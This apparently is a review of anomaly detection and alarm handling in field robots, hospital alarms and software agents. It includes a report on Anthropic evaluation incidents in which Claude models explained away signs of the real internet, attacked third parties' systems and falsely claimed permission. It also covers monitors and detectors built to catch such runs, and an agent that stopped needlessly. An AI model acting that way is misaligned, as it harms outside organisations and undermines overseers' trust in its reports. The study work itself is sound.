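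| | Test facility, 2023 | JET, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of trial | 49 days | 35 days |
| Missions | 84 | 81 |
| Time spent on missions | 13 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Minor interventions | 12 | 10 |
| Serious interventions | 9 | 1 |
| Fatal interventions | 4 | 5 |
| Average time between serious or fatal interventions | 78 hours | 140 hours |

At the test facility, staff made nine serious interventions. In three they told the robot where it was, in three they restarted its navigation software, in two they restarted the camera software, and in one they restarted the software that tracks its position. Staff also restarted the whole software system three times and the robot's added computer once.

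Several of these problems came from a bug in the position-tracking software that appeared only after a long time, when heat had built up and the computer had slowed itself down. At JET, a program for managing the software sometimes shut everything down when an operator reconnected to the robot. Staniaszek and colleagues suspect that this program also caused three of the fatal interventions at the test facility, which they had been unable to explain. Monitoring the computer's temperature and checking that each program was still running might have caught both faults, which a monitor that looks for odd objects in camera images would have missed.

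The average times between interventions include the nights and weekends the robot spent on its charger. If only mission time is counted, staff made a serious or fatal intervention about once an hour at the test facility and once every three and a quarter hours at JET. Both measures are valid, since heat and software faults can build up while a robot is idle, but the mission-time figures are more relevant to a plant manager who wants more patrols. The longest stretches without a serious or fatal intervention were 14 and 15 days, compared with 28 days in the STRANDS project, which may have counted interruptions differently.

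An intervention log is weak evidence about missed anomalies. At the test facility, 57 of the 730 inspection tasks failed, and the published totals do not link these failures to interventions. A task can also appear to succeed but produce a useless picture. Nine photographs of the same electronics panel at JET, picked at random from 60, look very similar, which gives some reassurance on this point.

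AutoInspect can also look for changes in the site by comparing laser scans from different missions. At the test facility, it detected objects that the researchers had moved on purpose and some shelving whose move they had not planned. This was a demonstration with mostly staged changes. The researchers ran the comparison after the missions and gave no error rates.

### A soldering robot and the monitor it got later

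Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, put a two-armed robot on an electric motor production line in Pohang, South Korea. All of them work for Neuromeka, which runs the factory. The robot picked up each motor, pushed three cables into holes less than a millimetre wider than the cable tips, and soldered them. It finished 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, not counting three pauses, and succeeded in 322 of 324 insertion-and-soldering operations.

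Some simple detectors ran while the robot worked. When a force sensor under the motor detected that a cable was stuck, the robot pulled the cable back a few millimetres and tried again. If an insertion took too long, the robot threw the cable away and took a new one. These responses suit uncertain alarms, because a false alarm wastes only a few seconds or a cable.

The two failures were missed anomalies. In both cases, the cable caught on the edge of the hole, bent and snapped in, which made it vibrate. It was fully inserted for a moment, so the software that checks for success signalled the robot to move on. The cable then settled only partly inserted. Staff found both faults during routine inspection and fixed each in about 47 seconds.

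The three pauses had more ordinary causes. Solder jammed in the feeder once, and an operator twice forgot to load the cables. The robot could not detect that they were missing.

Kim and colleagues added a monitor for eight kinds of anomaly after the run, so they tested it on faults they staged. They ran 60 trials for each kind, some with a fault and some without. The detection rate was 100% for five kinds, including a motor of the wrong size and a jammed feeder. It was 98.3% for foreign objects, 96.7% for missing or incorrect cables and 78% for failed soldering.

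These percentages probably measure accuracy rather than recall, since they match 59, 58 and 47 correct answers out of all 60 trials. They therefore seem to count both missed faults and false alarms as errors. Even a perfect score in 60 trials is compatible with an error rate of nearly 5%. If all those errors were false alarms, a check at each of 324 operations could stop the line about 15 times in a run like the one in Pohang. The monitor may be much better than that, but finding out would take a long run with it switched on.

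The planned responses vary in how well they fit the problem. To prevent another premature success signal, the robot now requires the signal to last half a second, which adds almost no delay. If there is a foreign object on the table, the robot stops until someone removes it. Kim and colleagues say such objects generally do not disrupt the robot's work, so a note to the operator, who visits every 12 to 15 minutes anyway, might be enough. Those visits remain necessary because the monitor is weakest at detecting bad soldering.

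A separate safety monitor did run live, using lidar to detect people near the robot. It slowed the robot to 70% of normal speed when they were close and stopped it when they entered its workspace. Kim and colleagues replayed data from ten motors and estimated that the monitor added 9% to production time, whereas a simpler rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 20 cm of the table would have added 23%. The comparison measures needless delay, not whether either system would have missed a person. They describe the monitor as a prototype without safety certification.

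### An underwater vehicle and an operator who diagnose faults together

Faults under water are hard to diagnose because people can't easily inspect the robot in person. *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes AURA, a system that helps the operator of a remotely controlled vehicle work out the cause of an anomaly. The vehicle is less autonomous than the other robots in this section because a person steers it through a cable.

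AURA runs a simulation of the vehicle, known as a digital twin, which receives the same commands as the real one. It raises an alarm when the Mahalanobis distance between the two exceeds a threshold. Because currents can slowly change what is normal, AURA updates its averages during operation:

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × latest difference,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast it adapts. It does this only while the operator confirms that all is well, and leaves out confirmed faults. Unlike the moving window used by Khalastchi and colleagues, it therefore does not absorb lasting faults once the operator has confirmed them.

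After an alarm, a small language model describes the deviation in words. A larger model searches technical sources, suggests likely causes and discusses them with the operator, who makes the final diagnosis. AURA stores the confirmed diagnosis so that the small model can use it when a similar deviation occurs. Neither model can control the vehicle.

Buchholz and colleagues tested AURA in a water tank by pushing the vehicle or obstructing its movement, with five repetitions for each of three types of disturbance. An operator and AURA needed an average of 6.2 turns of conversation to agree on a cause when AURA had no stored cases, and 1.8 when it had five. One expert's average rating of how specific AURA's first descriptions were rose from 2.7 to 4.8 out of 5.

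Quicker agreement is useful only if the diagnosis is right. The stored cases covered the same broad types of disturbance as the test, which probably helped. In the open sea, a model with several snagged cables among its stored cases might suggest a snagged cable when a thruster is failing, and a busy operator might agree. The tank test results did not include counts of false alarms or missed faults. Buchholz and colleagues plan sea trials.

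*Identifying sensing deviations*, guidance from the ALADDIN demonstrator project, describes an anomaly detector for free-swimming underwater gliders. The detector learned from 100,000 samples of healthy gliders, and the project tested it on 43,000 samples that included seven anomalies, among them a glider that had lost a wing. Seven anomalies could show whether the detector responds to serious damage, but they are far too few to estimate how often it would miss a fault. The guidance also gives no false-alarm rate.

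### What false alarms do to the people who receive them

Engineers usually set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing a problem. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, the resulting frequent false alarms can make operators distrust the system and respond more slowly and less often. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

The largest alarm counts come from hospitals. Devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and over 80% of alarms need no action, according to studies cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a count of 950 to 987 a day, of which 70.8% were valid and 15.3% false. Both sets of figures can be right because a valid alarm may need no action, for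 example when a patient's heart rate changes briefly. Robots have the same problem when they detect anomalies that are real but harmless.

Nurses often respond by silencing the alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses silenced, ignored, switched off or were slow to answer 61.1% of alarms. After the hospital introduced a manual on handling alarms, the figure was still 53.1%. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* surveyed nurses in Makkah, Saudi Arabia, and found that those in units with frequent false alarms often disabled the alarms. These studies cannot fully separate the effect of false alarms from that of a heavy workload, since the busiest units may also have the most false alarms.

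In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed dashcam videos to licensed drivers, who had to respond to hazards as quickly as possible. In the first experiment, with 46 drivers, every video contained a hazard and beeps warned of 80% of them. A beep half a second before the hazard began made drivers respond about 400 milliseconds faster. At 100 km/h, a car covers 11 metres in that time. Beeps that came as late as a tenth of a second after the hazard began still helped.

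In the second experiment, with 48 new drivers, only half of the videos contained a hazard, so some beeps were false alarms. 80% of the beeps were correct for one group and 50% for the other. The beeps no longer made either group faster at detecting hazards. A statistical comparison favoured no effect over some effect by more than ten to one.

An 80% share of correct alarms is better than PAAD's in the field, where 10 of 19 detections were real. But Song and Wolfe's result may not carry over to robot operators. Their drivers were watching the road closely and located hazards correctly 93% of the time, so they had little need for a warning. Someone supervising a robot is often doing something else, and may learn something from even an unreliable alarm. Song and Wolfe also point to driving-simulator studies in which imperfect warnings did help. Some of those studies had eight or fewer false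 alarms per session, while Song and Wolfe's drivers heard at least 20.

Misses can reduce trust as much as false alarms do. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that most studies that found false alarms more damaging used difficult tasks, in which people often did not notice the misses. In a study with errors that were easy to notice, both kinds reduced trust by similar amounts. An operator who sees a robot drive into a ditch without warning may lose more trust in it than one who gets a few needless calls.

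### Ways to reduce false alarms, and what they miss

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but that leads to more misses. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment in which people searched for mines with help from an automated detector. The researchers compared two settings that were each right about 83% of the time. The first raised false alarms in 12 of 50 cases without a mine and missed 5 of 50 mines. The second raised 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For mines, it is probably the first setting.

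PAAD and the improved soldering robot both wait for a signal to persist. If a detector made ten checks a second and each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, it would raise 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring three high scores in a row would cut this to about one every 28 hours. PAAD used this rule and still averaged about one false detection every two minutes in the weeds, because a leaf that blocks the camera usually blocks it for more than three checks. The rule also slightly delays every real alarm and misses any problem that shows up for fewer than three checks.

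Many systems show an operator only the alarms that recur often enough. Gupta and colleagues describe this as the main method in use in 2018 and warn that it can hide a real alarm that occurs only once. For example, a single jolt may be the only sign that a robot has lost a bolt. Methods that adjust the required rate automatically have the same weakness, so it is safer to always show the most important alarms.

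Gupta and colleagues suggested learning from the operator instead. The system would start by showing every alarm and gradually hide the kinds the operator dismisses. They noted that nobody had yet seriously tried this in robotics. But tired operators also dismiss real alarms, as the nurses did, and the system would then learn to hide those too. AURA's approach is safer in this respect because it stores only diagnoses that the operator has worked through and confirmed. A system that learns from dismissals could keep showing a small sample of the hidden alarms to check whether it was right to hide them.

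*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) describes a related experiment in which a supervisor could remove obstacles from the paths of several robots. Supervisors sometimes removed obstacles that the robots had already detected and would have avoided. There were significantly fewer of these needless interventions when the robots learned from past interventions what the supervisor considered safe. Making the robots more cautious also reduced them, and the two methods did not differ significantly. The supervisors' trust did not rise significantly.

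Adapting the alarm settings to each case may work better. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 people cared for simulated patients with the default settings and 15 with settings adapted to each patient's condition. The adapted settings produced fewer alarms, and people responded to a larger share of them. For a farm robot, this could mean separate thresholds for clear and weedy rows. A problem could go unnoticed if someone applies the settings for one case to another, or forgets to change them when the patient's condition changes.

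Another option is to ask someone nearby before raising the alarm more widely. *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates* tested this for smartwatches that detect cardiac arrest. The wearer can cancel the alarm before the watch would call for help. In a pilot study with 25 people, wearers cancelled all but 6 of 416 alarms within 60 seconds, and most responded within the first few seconds. The wait should be as short as possible, because it also delays help for a person whose heart has stopped. A robot that has stopped safely in a field can wait much longer for a nearby worker to answer.

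Finally, a detector can avoid some false alarms by waiting until a problem is closer. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that the earlier a warning comes, the more likely the danger is to disappear before reaching the vehicle. PAAD, too, would raise more alarms about near misses if it predicted further ahead. A slow robot that can stop within a few centimetres loses little by waiting, but a faster or heavier machine needs the earlier warning.

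### Figures missing from the record

None of the four main cases gives both a false-alarm rate per operating hour and a count of missed faults for a live detector. PAAD comes closest, but its hourly rates have to be estimated from distance and speed, and its alarms never reached a working robot. The soldering robot's safety monitor ran live, but the published comparison gives lost production time, which includes both justified and needless stops.

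Missed faults are harder to count than false alarms because nobody is alerted to them, so someone has to check the work independently. The motor factory did this well by hanging a 2.5 kg weight from the soldered cables for a minute and measuring the electrical resistance between them. On the farm, failures were hard to overlook because a person had to rescue the robot after each one. An inspection robot needs a deliberate check, such as having a person repeat some of its rounds and compare the results.

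The reports also contain little information about the people who respond to alarms. A useful log would record when each alarm sounded, when someone responded, what they did and whether their action was necessary. Without the response times, a company cannot tell whether its staff have begun to ignore the robot's alarms.

The 2024 review of robotic missions by Chirayil Nandakumar and colleagues offers only limited support for the view that these gaps are general. They excluded studies with results only from simulation, so their selection should favour work on real robots. Their summary table lists what each of 14 studies counted as an anomaly and which data the detector used, but it omits false-alarm rates, operating hours and missed faults. The studies themselves may still report such figures; PAAD, one of the 14, includes a count of false detections. The review's search also ended in September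 2022, before the trials of AutoInspect, the soldering robot and AURA.

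## Software agents whose surroundings did not match their instructions

A software agent carries out long computer tasks, such as repairing a program or running an experiment, and it usually leaves a fuller record than a robot in a field. It has no camera or lidar, so a detector has to work from that record. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write a run of n steps as

T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}.

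Here I is the instruction. At each step, r is the reason the agent writes down, a is its action, such as running a command, and o is the result that comes back. (A different Liu wrote about robot arms that ask an expert for movements.)

The results take the place of sensor readings. The agent's written reasons can show how it interpreted a result, but they may be incomplete or wrong because they come from the agent being checked.

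### Exercises that reached the real internet

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examines four cases in which a model's instructions were false. Each model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

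| Model | What did not fit | The model's explanation | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Real websites and genuine security certificates | An elaborate simulated internet | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Its target went offline, and most of its tests pointed to the real internet | A sealed copy of the internet | Entered an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company as real |
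| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A live website with real users | A real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded user data and changed records |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Its target became unreachable | Other machines belonged to the exercise | Tried repeatedly to give up, and entered a third party's system |

The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and nobody stepped in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 runs. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

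After finding the fourth incident in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Only about one flagged record in a million belonged to such an incident, which would make human review impractical but was manageable for a second automatic check.

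### Evidence that the models explained away

Mythos 5 noticed the mismatch early. It wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable, then concluded that this internet was simulated. According to Anthropic, its reasons were that it did not recognise the issuers of the security certificates and that the systems showed a date in 2026. When automatic security scanners installed the software, the model described them as scripted actors.

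Anthropic later showed each result from the run, without its context, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in only 1% of its steps. It had described the results as part of the simulation in 72% and had not addressed whether the system was real in 27%.

Some of this gap is reasonable. The model in the run had read an instruction that ruled out internet access, and each result in a good simulation can look real. But its doubts that it was in a simulation should have grown as the evidence built up, and instead they shrank. Anthropic replayed the run to many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in nearly 90% of its answers. By step 250 the figure was about 15%, and when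 it published the software, more than a thousand steps later, it was close to zero. The model had come to treat the evidence as normal, much as the drone detector with the moving window came to treat lasting faults as normal.

The simulation theory was also too flexible to test. A perfect copy of the internet would give the same results as the real one, so no ordinary result could make either one more likely. A model in that position should remain uncertain and account for that uncertainty when it acts.

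The internal research model did run tests but interpreted the results selectively. It counted 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while a fresh copy counted 66%. Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In 89% of its answers to later questions it said the company was real, and in 75% it said it had permission to be there. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it answered every time that it had none.

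### Why carrying on was reckless

Anthropic uses "recklessness" for a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The best evidence for it comes from replays in which researchers added signs that the system was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. A more sensitive detector would not have helped, because the model had already stated the doubt and given it too little weight.

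In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. Even a 1% chance was too high to justify continuing. With the invented figures from the earlier robot example, asking for help was already the best response at 1%, and wrongly continuing is probably worse here because it means attacking a stranger's systems.

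Stopping was not always easy. No person took part during the runs, so a question might have gone unanswered, and the command that the early Opus 4.6 used to end its task did not work. But the agents did not need a command to leave outside systems alone. A working exit made a large difference. When the researchers replayed the internal model's run with a way to end the task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four steps of finding that its target was offline.

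That model's decision to stop may have been luck. In replays from the same point, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. The July disclosure had presented the decision as an encouraging sign.

Reminders also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a message telling it to stay within its task, but in only 40% when the message came three steps earlier. A limit stated once at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore have little effect by the end.

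In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but in September it acknowledged that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. There was an operational failure, because closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic found no sign that the models were concealing their actions or pursuing goals of their own. However, it was investigating its own products and relied heavily on language models to grade the answers. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

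### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new live monitor that looks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Testers must now state which systems are in scope and should check beforehand that the task can be solved.

They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left the connection open. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false, and the model would have to explain the contradiction.

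The company also tried a monitor that reads records after a run. It flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions without the model's written reasons and about 1% with them. Those reasons repeatedly described a simulation. With the internal research model, however, the written reasons revealed the harm, so it makes sense to check each run both with and without them.

Training may have made Mythos 5 more likely to carry on rather than stop. Anthropic trained two versions. The first practised on some impossible tasks, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The second did not, partly because the developers suspected that such tasks made the model lazy, and it also lost reward for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second version, which employees found more usable, but now calls leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more training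 of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. The effect of discouraging questions is less clear, because the developers made both changes at once.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise, but still performed poorly. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after describing the environment as simulated, which it was. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which reported a separate incident with Mythos 5, disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

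### Finding the step where a run went wrong

TrajAD is a detector that reads an agent's record, decides whether the run is normal and, if not, names the first bad step. Liu and colleagues define three types of anomaly:

- **Task failure:** the agent reasons wrongly or takes an incorrect action, and does not complete the task.
- **Process inefficiency:** the agent completes the task, but with loops or detours.
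- **Unwarranted continuation:** the agent carries on although the task is impossible or already finished.

The third type is closest to the incidents in which a model's target had gone offline.

Records of flawed runs with the bad step marked are scarce, so the researchers made their own. They inserted an error at a chosen step in each of 34,436 correct runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks, and a language model wrote the rest of each run to match. This produced 31,742 flawed runs, which they paired with the originals. People who reviewed 500 examples agreed with the marked step 94.5% of the time.

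They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 90% of the data and tested it on the rest. The other models in the table had no special training. To score in the last column, a model had to name the right step and describe the error in a way that at least loosely matched the true one. The researchers added the second requirement because models often guessed the right step without identifying what was wrong with it.

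| Model | Precision | Recall | Error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 53.8% |

Training helped far more with locating errors than with detecting them, and it carried over only partly to new kinds of work. When the researchers left the simulated physical tasks out of the training, TrajAD detected flawed runs of those tasks nearly as well as before, but its score for locating the errors fell from 53% to 38%.

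Half of the test runs were flawed, a much higher share than most operators would see. If the figures in the table describe the flawed runs, TrajAD raised false alarms on about 17% of the sound ones. If only one run in 20 were flawed, about a fifth of TrajAD's alarms would be real. The errors were also artificial, and TrajAD may have learned to recognise how the language model wrote them.

Locating the error is meant to let the agent return to the state before it and try again without restarting the whole task. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this works. With a location score of about 54%, the agent would often go back to the wrong place. Although an agent can restore an old version of a file, it cannot undo some other actions, such as releasing software that strangers have already installed.

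### Sound work that looks like a loop

Liu and colleagues call a run inefficient if a shorter one would have reached the same result. In hindsight, most work on hard problems fits this definition. For example, a programmer who finds a bug on the tenth attempt could have skipped the first nine.

Suppose an agent runs the same test ten times. If it edits the program between tests and the error message keeps changing, it is probably making progress. If neither the program nor the message changes, it is stuck. The list of commands may look similar in both cases, so a detector that only counts repeated commands would confuse them. The detector also has to check whether each repetition changed something or gave the agent new information.

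Even that rule fails when an agent is waiting. An agent that checks a five-hour job every few minutes gets the same answer until the job ends, but the checks are useful because the job may crash. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that set an alarm for five hours and left a job unchecked that had failed after five seconds.

### Failed robot episodes that passed as normal

Agon is a research system in which language-model agents plan, run and audit experiments. In one robotics experiment, the trained robot never touched its target object in 1,280 episodes. Every episode was recorded as completing normally, and Agon accepted the results. Sun and colleagues explain that Agon had no model of the expected results to compare them with.

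A simple check for whether the robot ever touched the object would have caught this. If the robot had even a 1% chance of touching it in each episode, the probability of no contact in 1,280 independent episodes would be less than one in 300,000. Someone would have to specify beforehand that a robot trained to handle an object should sometimes touch it. The check would not have helped with Mythos 5, which had already stated its doubt but needed a rule for acting on it.

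The example comes from the system's developers, who do not report how many anomalies Agon caught. It shows that several agents checking one another's work can all miss an obvious failure, but not how often this happens.

### The price of a needless stop

Agon also stopped when it should have continued. After several failed attempts, it said it was waiting for a human decision, although it had all the information it needed. Sun and colleagues lost a night of computing time as a result.

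A needless stop is usually much worse for a vehicle than for a software agent. A stopped vehicle may cause a crash on a freeway or block a street, as the robotaxis did in San Francisco, while a software agent can normally save its work and resume later.

Software agents should therefore stop at a much lower level of doubt. If stopping for the night costs $500 and attacking a real company would do $500,000 of damage, stopping is better once the chance that the company is real exceeds about one in 1,000. These figures are invented, but the damage would have to be far smaller to justify continuing when that chance is 5%.

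Needless stops still do harm when they are frequent, and they can lead developers to train the caution out of a model, as may have happened with Mythos 5. Some computer tasks are also dangerous to abandon halfway. An agent moving money between accounts or updating hospital records should finish or reverse the current operation before stopping.
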